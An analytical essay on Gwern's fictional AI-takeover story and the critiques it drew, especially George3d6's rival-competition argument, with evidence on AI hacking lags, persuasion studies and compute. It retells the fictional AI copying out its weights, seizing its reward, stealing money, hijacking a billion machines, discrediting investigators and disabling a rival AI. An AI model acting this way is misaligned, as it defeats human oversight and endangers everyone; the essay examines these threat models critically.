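# The debate over Gwern's Clippy story: could an AI take over the world by hacking within days?

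## The Clippy story and where it was debated

*It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* is a short story that Gwern Branwen published in March 2022. An artificial intelligence named Clippy escapes from a company's training run, steals cryptocurrency, hijacks about a billion computers and destroys humanity, all within about a month. Gwern describes each break-in, gives figures for most of them, and links many phrases to research papers and reports of real security failures. Readers who knew something about hacking, cryptocurrency or machine learning could therefore check the story's details. Many did, and they disagreed widely about whether anything like it could happen.

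The story is about a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming capability within hours, days or weeks, too fast for society to respond. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains why the speed matters. If AI improves gradually, everyone can see that something alarming is happening before it becomes a catastrophe, researchers can test systems slightly weaker than humans, and governments have time to act. A hard takeoff would leave no time for any of this.

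Gwern writes on gwern.net, a personal website funded by readers' donations, about subjects as varied as cognitive drugs, memory exercises and anime image collections. The most relevant essay there is about the *scaling hypothesis*, the idea that intelligence is just simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to varied experience on a large enough scale. The Clippy story builds its plot on that idea. In the preface, Gwern asks the reader to imagine a hard takeoff that relies only on known kinds of neural network and known effects of scale, and says the story may "help stretch your imagination and defamiliarize the 2022 state of machine learning".

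*Clippy²*, a post on the Scanalyst forum, said the story's premise needed only software and computing power that already existed. This slightly overstates the case, because Gwern sets the story in "20XX", on a tenth generation of Google's AI chips. The story's networks can also keep learning without losing old skills, a problem the narrator treats as one that researchers have since solved.

### The overnight run and the escape

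A researcher at MoogleBook, a fictional company, needs error bars to satisfy a peer reviewer. He starts one more run of HQU, an automated search for better neural networks, and goes out for drinks in San Francisco. HQU generates candidate networks, tests them on a wide range of games and tasks, and gives more computing power to those that earn the most reward. The run should finish by the next afternoon.

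The company doesn't have to tell anyone about the training run, because it stays under 50,000 petaflop-days, the level at which an international agreement called the Taipei Entente requires a month's notice and an ethics board's approval. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, the usual unit for measuring the computation used to train an AI. A petaflop-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, so the limit is roughly 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations. It was chosen with an earlier disaster in mind, the "FluttershAI incident", which apparently took more than 75,000 petaflop-days.

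At about three in the morning, HQU abruptly becomes able to picture itself as an agent in a world. Its training text includes a snippet from an old website about an AI called Clippy that turns on its makers in order to produce paperclips. The name, like the story's title, plays on the animated paperclip that used to offer help in Microsoft Office. HQU assigns a probability of 0.001% to being Clippy. Even this tiny chance sways its choices, because a one-in-100,000 chance at a prize outweighs the ordinary reward if the prize is more than 100,000 times as large, and seizing control of its own scoring system would bring a reward that big. HQU then treats each Clippy-like choice it makes as further evidence that it is Clippy, and its estimate reaches 0.1% and keeps climbing.

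HQU has live internet access because MoogleBook wants agents that can cope with real websites and their glitches. One of these sites has a form that runs on old, carelessly written code, so it probably has a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone make it do what its owner did not intend. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability. The exploit here is an SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and the site executes them without checking the input. Clippy uses it to copy out its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained neural network. The weights fill 50 terabytes, which MoogleBook's researchers consider a trivial amount, so the company's alarms for outgoing data do not go off. The copy lands on a cloud server whose owner will not notice, and it runs about as slowly as it would on a laptop until it can download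 standard hacking tools and look for more machines.

Clippy must now choose between hiding and acting fast. Only one free copy exists, and Clippy cannot tell whether anyone at MoogleBook has noticed the theft. If nobody has, working quietly for years or even decades would give it the better chance, but if somebody has, waiting would be fatal, because whoever finds the one server can stop it. Clippy is almost sure that it got away unseen, but with so large a reward at stake, it acts on the remaining doubt and chooses speed. The researcher is in fact still asleep, and the narrator calls the choice an understandable and arguably unavoidable mistake. Clippy's haste in the rest of the story therefore comes from the risk of discovery, and Gwern does not claim that haste would be an escaped AI's best plan in general.

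### From stolen coins to a billion machines

On Friday in the story, Clippy goes after money by attacking a new cryptocurrency, worth a few billion dollars in total, that relies on zero-knowledge proofs. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and some cryptocurrencies use such proofs to confirm that a payment is valid while hiding its details. Because outsiders cannot count the coins, a flaw in the proofs may let someone create new ones unseen. Clippy finds such a flaw in the code's floating-point arithmetic, the rounded arithmetic computers use for fractions. It inflates the supply by more than 20%, sells on the exchanges and moves the proceeds through other cryptocurrencies to hide the trail. Much later it learns that the currency's designers had planted the flaw, intending to run off with the money.

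By Saturday traders and developers have noticed the bulk sales and worked out the cause, but Clippy has already cashed out and is buying all the cloud computing it can get. To do this it must pass the identity checks that banks, exchanges and cloud providers run on clients, known as KYC ("know your customer"). It uses credentials from machines it has hijacked, including some whose owners it paid to hack themselves. Spending limits on new cloud accounts are harder to get around, because raising them can mean talking to a sales representative. Clippy holds those conversations by video, using a synthetic face and joking about cheap webcams.

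On Sunday Clippy is spending $50 million an hour from a stock of several hundred million dollars. Even $500 million would last only ten hours, so this stage of the plan has to succeed within a day. The rented machines are scattered and badly connected, which makes them poor for training a new model but good for search, which means trying many lines of reasoning and keeping the best. Gwern borrows a rule of thumb from game-playing AI: ten times the computation adds about 200 Elo points (the rating scale used in chess), enough to turn an even contest into a 75% chance of winning. Clippy has over 100 times its earlier computation, which by the same rule means 400 points and a chance of about 91%. Gwern then applies the rule to finding flaws in source code, where it fits less well because there is no equal opponent to define the scale.

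Clippy considers earning money honestly, for instance by taking in outsourced work or trading stocks, but rejects this as too slow. It looks instead for a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to the people who could fix it. A public bug report about log files that will not decompress leads it to one in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on servers, phones and household gadgets everywhere. The flaw lets an intruder write data to files that only an administrator should be able to change.

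Clippy releases a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself, which crosses the public internet in about 15 minutes. Gwern jokingly puts the total number of affected devices at "14 squillion", but Clippy keeps only the billion or so with enough processing power of their own, such as those with separate graphics chips. On each it adds a user account with a dull technical name and installs a back door that resembles ransomware. These devices form a botnet, a network of hijacked computers controlled by someone other than their owners. Clippy's computing power has now grown more than 10,000-fold. In a second theft, it refills its funds by sending deceptive messages to a game company's staff and stealing half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency.

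Gwern assumes that an infection on this scale would be noticed. Clippy's stealth gives it "entire hours" before anyone detects the zero-day, and by Monday researchers are analysing the worm. The plot requires that they fail to understand it for two more days.

### Discovery, shutdown and the ending

Clippy gains those two days by attacking the people investigating. It posts hateful comments in the style of individual researchers, whose employers then fire them. Colleagues who suspect a coordinated campaign sound like conspiracy theorists. One copy of Clippy, writing a reply every second, can keep more than 3,600 people arguing, with each waiting an average of an hour between replies. Clippy then targets everyone it can reach online with tailored ideologies and blackmail, and rehearses its deceptions on models that imitate presidents.

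One system, LevAIthan, does recognise the danger on Monday. It is a national laboratory's AI, perhaps 100 times the size of HQU. Its builders have kept it safe by dividing it into weak parts that communicate only in messages people can read, which also makes it slow. When it finally urges its overseers to push "the big red button", the managers start a second run to rule out a false alarm. Before that run finishes, Clippy sends hijacked drones and bomb threats, which set off the laboratory's own emergency charges and cut the machine's connections. On Tuesday Clippy breaks into a private supercomputer and puts most of the botnet to work training a larger successor, using a new method that shortens decades of training to days.

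On Wednesday, investigators connect the hacks and the strange demand for cloud computing with the botnet, take apart the software on one infected machine, and realise how much computing power a rogue AI now commands. On Thursday, the better-organised parts of the internet carry out old plans to disconnect. The successor, Clippy2, starts up the same day. On balance, the shutdown helps Clippy2, because companies that obey the order go offline and a global recession begins, while countless separate networks, cables and satellite links keep running.

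Gwern totals the computation on the second Friday. HQU had used 4,096 processors for a day, each worth at least eight ordinary devices, or about 33,000 device-days. Half of the billion hijacked machines, running for seven days, provide 3.5 billion device-days. That is about 100,000 times as much as HQU had, and 1,000 times the largest run that humans had carried out. Seven days is an overestimate, since the machines join only on Sunday, but five days would still give about 76,000 times as much as HQU had. Clippy2 matches or exceeds the best human minds at nearly everything. The first Clippy carried out every break-in up to this point, though the narrator rates it well below human experts, as good only for "basic security research and finding obvious bugs".

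The story describes the killing only briefly. Clippy2 designs swarms of self-copying nanomachines, and one month in, the remaining nuclear missiles launch. Gwern later complained that readers kept missing two other ways Clippy kills people: it provokes a nuclear war and orders plagues from commercial gene-synthesis firms.

Some readers found this last stage the least convincing. One asked what Clippy could do after taking over the internet, since making anything new takes factories and physical labour, and thought that such an open attack risked panicking humans into shutting everything down. Another, PoignardAzur, argued that people could switch off internet exchanges and major data centres within minutes. Gwern replied that Russia had spent about a decade trying to build even a partial off switch for one country's internet, and that Ukrainians were controlling armed drones through the Starlink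 satellite network. PoignardAzur granted that, on the story's assumptions, Clippy could kill everyone, but doubted that it would last long afterwards, because it would have to rebuild mines, power stations and chip factories using only existing robots. These objections do not address the earlier steps, and the hijacking of a billion machines would be a disaster whatever happened afterwards.

### Publication and venues

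The story began as a reply on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and the dangers of AI. On 9 March 2022 Gwern gave it its own post there, titled *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, with the full text on gwern.net. The newsletter *March 2022 News* (2022) listed it among the month's writings.

Gwern hoped people would read the story twice, first taking the details for made-up technobabble and then, with the links visible, finding that many of them had a source. Gwern.net gained a "reader-mode" for this purpose, which hides the links until the reader reaches the end. An audio version followed in October 2022. Gwern has also kept revising the text. A joke about Twitter as "the service formerly known as X" almost certainly dates from after the company's 2023 name change, so anyone who treats the story as a prediction from March 2022 should allow for later additions.

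The LessWrong post drew 121 comments. Ruby, one of the site's moderators, "curated" it, meaning he selected it for wider attention, and hoped that all stories like it would "remain fiction". Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, had two threads, one of them in 2023, after ChatGPT had made the subject topical. There were also threads on the EA Forum, where people in the effective altruism movement discuss how to do the most good, and on the Reddit forums r/slatestarcodex, for readers of the blog Slate Star Codex, and r/rational, for fiction whose characters solve problems by reasoning.

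Much of the response had little to do with hacking. Readers argued about the dense prose and its links, the meaning of "plausible", and why an AI that wants reward would not simply set its own score to the maximum and stop. On Hacker News, they also argued at great length about capitalism. On the break-ins, a LessWrong commenter who works with zero-knowledge proofs disputed the flaw in the currency, while other readers defended the story as an illustration that should not be judged as a forecast. The blogger George3d6 responded with an essay arguing that rival attackers would have found and closed Clippy's routes long before Clippy appeared.

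## The argument that rivals would already have closed each route

George3d6 posted his reply, "It looks like you're trying to take over the narrative", on LessWrong, probably in the second half of 2022, judging by comments that mention that year's monkeypox outbreak and speculate about GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. He found Gwern's story well thought out and amusing, but also dangerous, because people were citing it to support their fear that an AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone. He therefore went through it passage by passage and declared each step impossible on its own.

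Most of his objections make the same point, that rivals would already have closed any route an AI might take. Botnets are his clearest example. He says he would try running one for fun if it were easy, but people with more time and skill have already infected the easy machines. Without a zero-day of his own, he would be fighting a thousand other botnets for the same devices. He argues that an escaped AI would face the same competition. If a general-purpose AI can learn to find exploits and infect computers, then thousands of systems built for that purpose must have learned to do so long before, so any machine worth having is already infected or patched.

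He makes the same argument about the cryptocurrency theft: if software could find a flaw worth billions in a new currency, somebody would already have written it and taken the money. Economists argue similarly that easy profits in stock markets attract traders until the profits disappear. On the hijacked drones, he says that hostile nations would have worked hard to exploit any such weakness, so the easy flaws would have been used up by attackers or fixed by defenders years earlier. He accuses Gwern of imagining a "single actor world", in which one party is clever and everyone else does nothing. He says this about the Linux kernel, but it applies to nearly every step in the story. The main exception is buying cloud computing, where he relies on the checks that banks and sellers make on their customers.

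### What the argument assumes

Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whatever Clippy takes, whether a badly protected computer, a flawed currency or a gullible person, is valuable to others too.
2. Before a general-purpose AI learns to take such a thing, specialised systems and teams exist that can take it at least as well.
3. Those who can take it do so, or else defenders learn of the danger and close the opening.
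4. So when Clippy arrives, nothing valuable is left that it can easily take.

The argument depends mostly on the premise about specialised rivals. Clippy's rivals must be about as good as Clippy at the particular task, and must have been that good for long enough to search the same software and use or repair the flaws they found. A thousand weaker botnet operators would not stop an attacker who finds flaws that none of them can see. George3d6 partly allows for this by making an exception for anyone with a zero-day, which is how Clippy gets its billion machines. To rule out that route, he has to argue that no newcomer would find a zero-day first, which again depends on how strong the rivals are.

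The story partly supports his argument. Its narrator rates the first Clippy well below human experts and credits it only with finding obvious bugs. If so, the rivals his argument requires already exist, because human security researchers are better than Clippy and have been looking for bugs for decades. Clippy's advantage over them is computing power, most of which it buys with the proceeds of its first theft. His argument is therefore strongest against that theft, which Clippy has to carry out before it can afford to think faster than anyone else.

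Yet the same theft shows that a flaw can survive after a rival has found it. The currency's designers had planted the flaw but had neither used it nor closed it. Real flaws can also stay open after they are found. One commenter told George3d6 that companies find vulnerabilities and sell them to governments, which keep them secret for later use. The commenter also said that attack and defence are not symmetrical. An AI that can break into a system may be unable to repair it as cheaply, the defenders may not have that AI, and if they do, running it may cost more than they expect to save.

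Rivals may also want different things from Clippy, which weakens the premise that they would already have tried the same attacks. Another commenter thought that an AI with radically nonhuman motives, and at most ten times as intelligent as people, could plausibly bring down civilisation, and that this hasn't happened yet because most people don't want it to. A criminal with a profitable botnet has good reason not to infect every Linux machine on Earth in 15 minutes, because every government would then go after a business that needs years to pay off. Clippy needs the machines for only a few days. Competition between people seeking profit is therefore weak evidence about attacks that would ruin any profit-seeker who tried them. Countries at war are a better comparison because they might well want to seize every drone in the sky, so George3d6's point about drones is stronger than his point about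 botnets.

### Adversarial processes and the word "intelligence"

George3d6 blames the story's mistakes on two habits he sees in most discussion of AI risk. One is neglecting what he calls adversarial processes, in which many capable actors compete and each limits what the others can take. He expects that once people can build extremely intelligent machines, there will be thousands or millions of them. Many would be narrow systems, built with expert knowledge and specially collected data for lucrative jobs such as finding bugs, predicting how proteins fold or getting people to click on advertisements. He agrees that these systems would be dangerous in human hands, but he thinks they would keep one another in check.

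George3d6's main example is social media. Platforms earn more when people scroll for longer, but users respond by trusting them less, using them less or leaving. If Reddit fills up with clickbait, its users can go to Facebook. If all the big platforms get worse together, users can move to decentralised ones such as Mastodon. Platforms therefore have a reason to stay tolerable. Reddit, for example, lets people see only the communities they have chosen. George3d6 expects AI hacking to develop in the same way. Each exploit found is a step towards safer software, and attackers with many competitors will find that some of the rewards are in defensive work. He thinks the danger will therefore grow slowly enough for people to adapt.

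The comparison is weaker than it looks, because competition can correct a problem only if people notice it and have time to respond. Users can see that a platform is getting worse and can take months to leave, but the owner of a hijacked computer may notice nothing, and in the story Clippy's successor is running within a week of the escape.

He may well be right in the long run. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026), a post about a model made by the AI company Anthropic, predicts that AI will keep getting better at writing software, including secure software, and argues that defenders with AI will eventually have the advantage over attackers with AI. But an attacker like Clippy would strike before defenders had gained that advantage.

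George3d6 also complains that people use "intelligence" to fill in missing steps. They know a little about hacking, psychology or biology, feel close to understanding it, and assume that a somewhat cleverer mind could work out the rest. He thinks most problems can't be solved this way. Better calculus, he says, would never have removed the small error in astronomers' predictions of Mercury's orbit, which took 400 years of experiments and a new understanding of space and time to fix. He allows that a little extra cleverness does solve some problems, namely exercises written for students and most bugs in software that already works. He suspects that people interested in AI meet so many of these that they forget how unusual they are.

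This exception weakens his argument considerably, because nearly all of Clippy's early successes come from bugs in software that already works, including the web form, the currency and the Linux kernel. By his own account, that is where cleverness is most likely to pay off. Mercury is also an awkward example for him. Astronomers had known about the discrepancy in its orbit for more than fifty years when Einstein explained it in 1915, using a new theory and the old observations.

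He applies the same complaint to HQU's discovery that it could seize its own scoring system. He points out that sperm whales and humans are intelligent, yet neither has worked out what drives them or how to rewrite it. A commenter answered that animals can't easily rearrange their neurons, whereas a digital mind could change itself much more easily. In the story, HQU only has to realise that a score exists and is kept on somebody's computer, which doesn't require a deep understanding of its own motives.

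One reader tried to turn the quarrel about intelligence into questions that people could measure: how far can intelligence exploit people and the physical world, and how much effort does each improvement take? On effort, the reader proposed logarithmic returns, which means that each multiplication of resources by the same factor adds the same amount of progress. Gwern's rule of thumb from game-playing AI already has this form. If ten times the computation adds 200 Elo points, the gain from multiplying computation by *r* is

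200 × log₁₀(*r*) points.

Under this rule, doubling the computation adds only about 60 points, which turns an even contest into a 59% chance of winning. George3d6 would then be right that thinking for a bit longer changes little. But Clippy multiplies its computation by more than 100, which is a large gain even under this rule. So even if we accept his general view of intelligence, we still don't know whether Clippy could get 100 times the computing power, which depends on the money and the machines.

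### Whether a general-purpose AI would have equals

The longest exchange under the essay was about whether specialised systems come first. A commenter agreed that people build special-purpose tools in well-studied fields, and that these may beat general ones, but said GPT-2, the language model OpenAI announced in 2019, seemed to be contrary evidence. According to the commenter, GPT-2 led on many language tasks, even against models built for those tasks, because what it had learned from ordinary text helped more than their specialised tricks. The commenter also cited the "bitter lesson", the observation that more data and computing power have improved AI more reliably than specialisation has.

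GPT-2 was weaker evidence than this suggests. *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (latkes, 2019), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, quoted OpenAI's announcement of the model. OpenAI reported leading results on many tests of language modelling (predicting text), which GPT-2 was trained to do, but described its reading comprehension, translation, question answering and summarising as only "rudimentary". It was surprising that GPT-2 could do these other tasks at all, since it had not been trained for them.

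George3d6 asked for real benchmarks and offered his own experience. He had worked on turning English into computer code and on translating between programming languages, and had found that models trained on the task did better. He called the best version of GPT-3 at the time "horrible" at writing database queries. He also said that nobody bothered to train on unrelated data in protein folding or self-driving cars, despite enormous investment in both fields. His position was reasonable in 2022.

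George3d6 then said that a Clippy-sized model trained only to find exploits would beat a Clippy-sized model trained on everything. He thought he could defend the claim even for a specialist a thousandth of the size, though that would come down to arguing over benchmarks. The commenter accepted the equal-size version but doubted that anyone would build the specialist. Very large models are expensive to train, and a general model can spread that cost over hundreds of uses, while the cost of a model that only finds exploits has to be recovered from exploits alone. The first model of Clippy's size might therefore be much larger than any other in existence, in which case the specialised rivals in George3d6's argument would be too small.

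The commenter conceded that one part of Gwern's plot was "somewhat implausible": one engineer with access to a company's computers produces Clippy in a world without many specialised models. Something in the story's regulations would have to be stopping other people from training larger models. The commenter thought a large corporate or government project was much more likely to produce an AI without equals.

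The story has such regulations, but they don't solve this problem. The Taipei Entente makes it hard to train very large models, and Clippy's one stronger rival, LevAIthan, is too slow to stop it. But HQU's run falls below the reporting limit, and so would the same run at any other company. If one researcher can start it to satisfy a peer reviewer, other researchers could have started something similar the week before. The story therefore depends on HQU getting lucky with its final improvement, or on its rivals having been unlucky.

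The commenter also argued that even if there were many powerful AIs, this would not protect people. Humans constantly fight one another, yet humanity outlasted the Neanderthals. Competing American companies still pay taxes and support a common national defence. AIs with different goals might likewise agree to remove humans as a threat, and their competition might not preserve a breathable atmosphere unless all of them happened to want one. Another reader added that people have usually treated those much weaker than themselves badly, citing slavery and the treatment of animals. A third reader objected that slaveholders and other oppressors often wanted domination for its own sake, so history may be a poor guide to how machines with other goals would behave.

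If AIs did combine like this, George3d6 would be wrong to expect competition to provide safety. But such an alliance would not make the Clippy story more plausible, because in the story a single weak AI gets rich and spreads before anyone else has done so. George3d6 replied that he had only wanted to show the flaws in this particular story, not to settle whether language models could become gods. His essay goes further, though, and blames the same two habits for most discussion of AI risk.

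### Hacking skill and the length of a lead

By 2026 the strongest AI hackers were general-purpose models. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked AI hacking ability since 2023. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models including GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which people also use for ordinary writing and programming. According to Schneier on Security, the searching, pattern-matching and reasoning that make a model good at analysing software should also work on other systems of rules, such as a tax code, where the vulnerabilities are loopholes and accountants and lawyers exploit them.

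George3d6's equal-size claim could still be true. A model as large as the best ones but trained only on exploits might be a better hacker than any of them. But a team building a specialised hacking system can now start from a general model and add tools and further training, which is much cheaper than starting from nothing. Such specialists appear after the general model they are built on, whereas his argument requires them to have been at work long before it.

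Researchers have measured how long models stay behind, at least for open-weight models, whose developers publish the numbers that make up the network so that anyone can download them. Closed models are available only through the developer's own service. *Open-weight models*, a tracker kept by the research group Epoch AI, lists a finding of 16 October 2026 that open models were six to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months for recent models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

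The Decoder describes one of AISI's two methods, a set of 70 tasks at four levels of difficulty, from work that needs no technical background to expert challenges. The tasks cover finding vulnerabilities, attacking websites, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program operates by taking it apart). GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 from November 2025.

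The lead in general ability is about as long or a little shorter. Epoch AI found that, on an index combining many tests, the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months. The four-month gap is about as large as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so the leader is usually one upgrade ahead.

These figures don't fit either side's picture very well. George3d6 imagined rivals who had learned every trick "long ago", but a few months is not that long. It is still much longer than the story, in which Clippy goes from its escape to its successor's first day in under a week. An AI with a six-month lead could finish Gwern's whole plot before downloadable models caught up. The commenter's picture of a first giant model with no equals doesn't fit either, because the next best models are one upgrade behind and improving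 quickly.

The open-weight gap is also an imperfect measure here, because Clippy's rivals would include other companies' closed models. Those may be much closer to the leader, and Schneier on Security says that even Mythos "isn't unique". But the published comparisons begin when a model is released, and Clippy escapes on the night it becomes capable. The angry commenter had made this point about DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, whose newest work outsiders haven't seen. To hijack a couple of servers, a new model there would need to be only slightly better than other AIs and human hackers at finding a zero-day. That seems right, but it is much less obvious that a slight advantage would be enough to hijack a billion machines.

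Rivals who catch up can also open routes. Epoch AI reported on 29 October 2026 that GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. The exploits needed only one click from the victim. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users, and an attacker can use a fix to locate the flaw. George3d6 expected each discovery to make software safer. These repairs eventually do, but for a while they made an attack easier for anyone with a capable model and about $1,000.

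### Persuasion as a test case

George3d6 made the same argument against Clippy's campaign of tailored ideologies and blackmail. If near mind control over the internet were possible, he said, the world's largest companies would already have achieved it with purpose-built models and research. He granted that social media platforms have achieved something similar, but said that many capable people mostly ignore them. He also expected resistance to grow. He said that those who fell for QAnon, an American conspiracy theory, were mostly older and less educated, and that today's ten-year-olds will grow up knowing not to trust what they read online.

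This part of his argument is easier to test than the others, because researchers can measure how far an AI changes people's minds and compare it with the best human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues made this comparison in a series of studies, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). AI persuaded people more effectively than ordinary people did, and then more effectively than elite competitive debaters. The researchers wondered whether debaters were the right experts, since their skill comes from tournaments, so they turned to professional canvassers, whose long conversations had durably changed political attitudes in earlier field experiments.

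Nineteen canvassers from a British fundraising firm took part in the study. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 such conversations over a career. The canvassers moved people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points. The AI moved them by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5), for a total of nearly 13 points, almost twice the canvassers' effect.

People may change an answer on a questionnaire without changing what they do, so the researchers also ran a randomised experiment comparing how much the AI and canvassers from the same firm increased real donations to charity. The canvassers raised giving by 6.6 percentage points over a control group. The AI raised it by between 16.6 and 26.0 points (95% confidence interval), and even the lower end is two and a half times the canvassers' figure. The AI also received higher ratings than the canvassers on all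 seven persuasive mechanisms the researchers compared.

These results go against George3d6's reasoning. Fundraisers have a strong incentive to find out what makes people give, and they have had thousands of conversations to learn from. By his logic, they should have left little for a newcomer to discover, but they left a lot. His point about large companies fails for a different reason. A social media company makes money when people stay and click, so it has had little reason to find out how far it could change their convictions. Facebook's lack of mind control is therefore weak evidence that nobody could be more persuasive.

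His conclusion is stronger than his reasoning. A shift of 13 points is large for one conversation, but most people still hold roughly the same view afterward, and they have to be willing to have the conversation.

One of George3d6's commenters thought the easiest way to manipulate people unnoticed would be through Google, Twitter and Facebook, by biasing what they show and relying on people's existing beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues tested conversations, so their results don't show whether this would work. Clippy would also have very little time for it, since its conversion campaign starts only days before its successor takes over.

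The plot still works without mass conversion. Clippy only has to delay the researchers studying its worm for two days, which it does mainly by discrediting them and wasting their time. The experiments with canvassers didn't test such tactics. George3d6 expects people to learn to distrust the internet, but that may not help the researchers either. In the story, those who see a coordinated campaign and try to warn their colleagues sound like conspiracy theorists, and colleagues who had learned to be suspicious of sudden alarming claims online would be even less likely to believe them.

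## The complaint that the AI becomes competent overnight

George3d6 argued that rivals would reach every target before Clippy. Other critics question an earlier step in the story: how an ordinary training run could produce Clippy at all. These critics don't necessarily think AI is safe. One LessWrong reader called the way HQU turns into Clippy "very implausible", but was nervous enough about it to ask whether Gwern could block web crawlers from the page and have the Internet Archive remove its copies. Jacob Cannell, who expects AI to outcompete humans, rejected the story's central premise outright.

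### How HQU makes the jump

HQU's automated search is evolutionary. It builds small programs out of raw arithmetic operations, keeps the most successful and varies them. Gwern admits that this is about as stupid as a search can be and still work, but argues that it is feasible because good network designs are simple. A complete description of one takes about 1,000 bits. There are roughly 10³⁰¹ strings of that length, so blind guessing would be hopeless, and the search can succeed only if partly right designs earn some reward.

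The programs reinvent layered neural networks and then gradient descent, the standard method of training a network by repeatedly adjusting its numbers to reduce its errors. Eventually they develop a rule that lets a network keep learning in the middle of a task. The search now selects for learning to learn, the ability to quickly become good at whatever game comes up, rather than for skill at one game. Because the tasks vary so much, HQU does best with general methods, above all seizing control of its surroundings and adapting as it goes.

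HQU then gets lucky. It makes "a subtly better choice than usual" and the gains compound, but Gwern doesn't specify the choice. It might be one line that makes a simple kind of network work, a repair to the way HQU stores memories, a faulty processor that gives it extra resources, or a design that people abandoned 30 years earlier.

The last ingredient is "grokking", in which a network memorises its training examples and then, after much more training, rather suddenly finds the general rule behind them. In the story, grokking a set of tasks suddenly gives HQU a picture of itself as an agent. Researchers in the story had thought this would take a model at least 100 times larger than any in existence. The change makes only a small bump on the graphs, which average over all of HQU's tasks.

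In *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, HQU has programming skills at the 99th percentile, "like any HQU should". It already has the skill and suddenly gains a reason to use it, so the jump is smaller than many readers assumed. But this creates a difficulty, because if all the earlier runs also produced excellent programmers, people could already have used them to break into websites.

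### Whether one design fits the description

nostalgebraist, a blogger who writes about language models, had read many of the papers that Gwern links to and still couldn't work out what HQU was. His comment asks how many loops of learning there are, one inside another, and which of them contains the evolutionary search. It also asks what the thing that writes the programs takes as its input. Without answers, he didn't know how to read sentences in which "HQU" notices or wants something. The name might refer to the whole search, to one program it found, or to a single run of that program through a series of tasks.

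He thought the single run was the most natural reading, because only a system that goes through many tasks could remember having done so. But then HQU's world model would seem to vanish when the run ends, and the next run would have to rebuild it from scratch. In Gwern's current text, the final weights of each episode carry over into the next, which avoids this problem, though that detail may be a later addition.

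The amount of computation required is the harder problem. Each trial in an evolutionary search yields very little information, so the search needs an enormous number of them. If HQU's 50,000 petaflop-days were split equally among a million trials, each would get a twentieth of a petaflop-day. If that little computation can produce a mind able to plan the conquest of the world, anyone who already knew a good design could train it with 20 times as much by using a single petaflop-day. nostalgebraist therefore asked what the slightly less advanced models of that era were like, and why they hadn't "already eaten the world".

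The million is an invented figure, and HQU gives more of its budget to the agents that do well, which pass on what they have learned. It is still surprising that nobody had taken the final step before, and the fewer resources that step needs, the more surprising this is.

He also saw no reason for the jump to be grokking. Grokking starts from memorisation, and the story needs only some sudden gain in ability. His complaint is stronger than he made it, because Gwern says that MoogleBook designed HQU's tasks to make memorisation fail. A network that can't succeed by memorising has no obvious reason to go through the long delay that makes grokking look sudden.

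A smaller dispute concerned MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing program that plans by tree search, which means working through possible moves and the replies to them. Gwern cites it when describing how HQU learns to search inside its own network. A commenter called LGS objected that MuZero's programmers wrote the search themselves, so the program doesn't show that a network can learn one. On this point, nostalgebraist sided with Gwern, arguing that MuZero's training teaches the network to predict the result of the search, so the network may learn to do some searching itself. LGS wanted to see such a network beat humans at Go with the programmed search switched off.

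The point matters because HQU's turn to takeover depends on planning. It imagines a takeover, which it has never tried, and estimates that the reward would be enormous. Another reader doubted that training would produce this habit, since reward strengthens whatever a system has just done and need not teach it to calculate the value of something new. Gwern makes the calculation possible by giving HQU a learned model of the world and a learned estimate of reward, as MuZero has. But that doesn't explain why HQU should rely on its estimate in a situation so unlike anything in its training.

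### Cannell's objection about computing power

In 2023, soon after the release of GPT-4, Cannell argued on LessWrong with a commenter who was apparently Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*. Cannell had written a post arguing that the human brain is close to the physical limits of efficiency. If so, an AI would need about as much computation as a brain to match one, and much more to greatly surpass it. The commenter replied that the efficiency that matters is how well a system does at research or at taking over the world with a given amount of money and computing power. The commenter added that planes may use more energy than birds per kilogram carried but are still far more useful in war and trade.

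The commenter called the story "unrealistic in a bunch of ways", but asked whether it broke any of Cannell's limits and how Gwern would have to change it. Cannell answered that, in the story, an evolutionary search using less than 5 × 10²⁴ operations suddenly produces a superintelligence in a world that seems to lack even human-level AI. He thought human-level AI alone would take about that much computation.

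His figure comes from the Taipei Entente's reporting limit of about 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which HQU's run stays below. Cannell said this was about the amount of compute used to train GPT-4, though earlier in the same exchange he had guessed 10²⁵ for GPT-4. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is about 2 × 10²⁵, nearly five times the limit. Epoch AI also estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in 2025. That is more than 100 times the limit, and slightly more than LevAIthan would have used if it was 100 times HQU's size. A company was therefore selling access to a model on the scale of Gwern's secret national project within about three years of the story's publication.

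A training run of HQU's size can produce a more capable model than Cannell's comparison suggests. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in December 2024 that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word) and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is under the Taipei limit. V3 was far less capable than Clippy, but DeepSeek reported scores comparable to those of GPT-4o, a better model than the original GPT-4. V3 needed about a sixth of GPT-4's computation, so better methods and data must have contributed a good deal, contrary to Cannell's claim that essentially all recent progress came from hardware.

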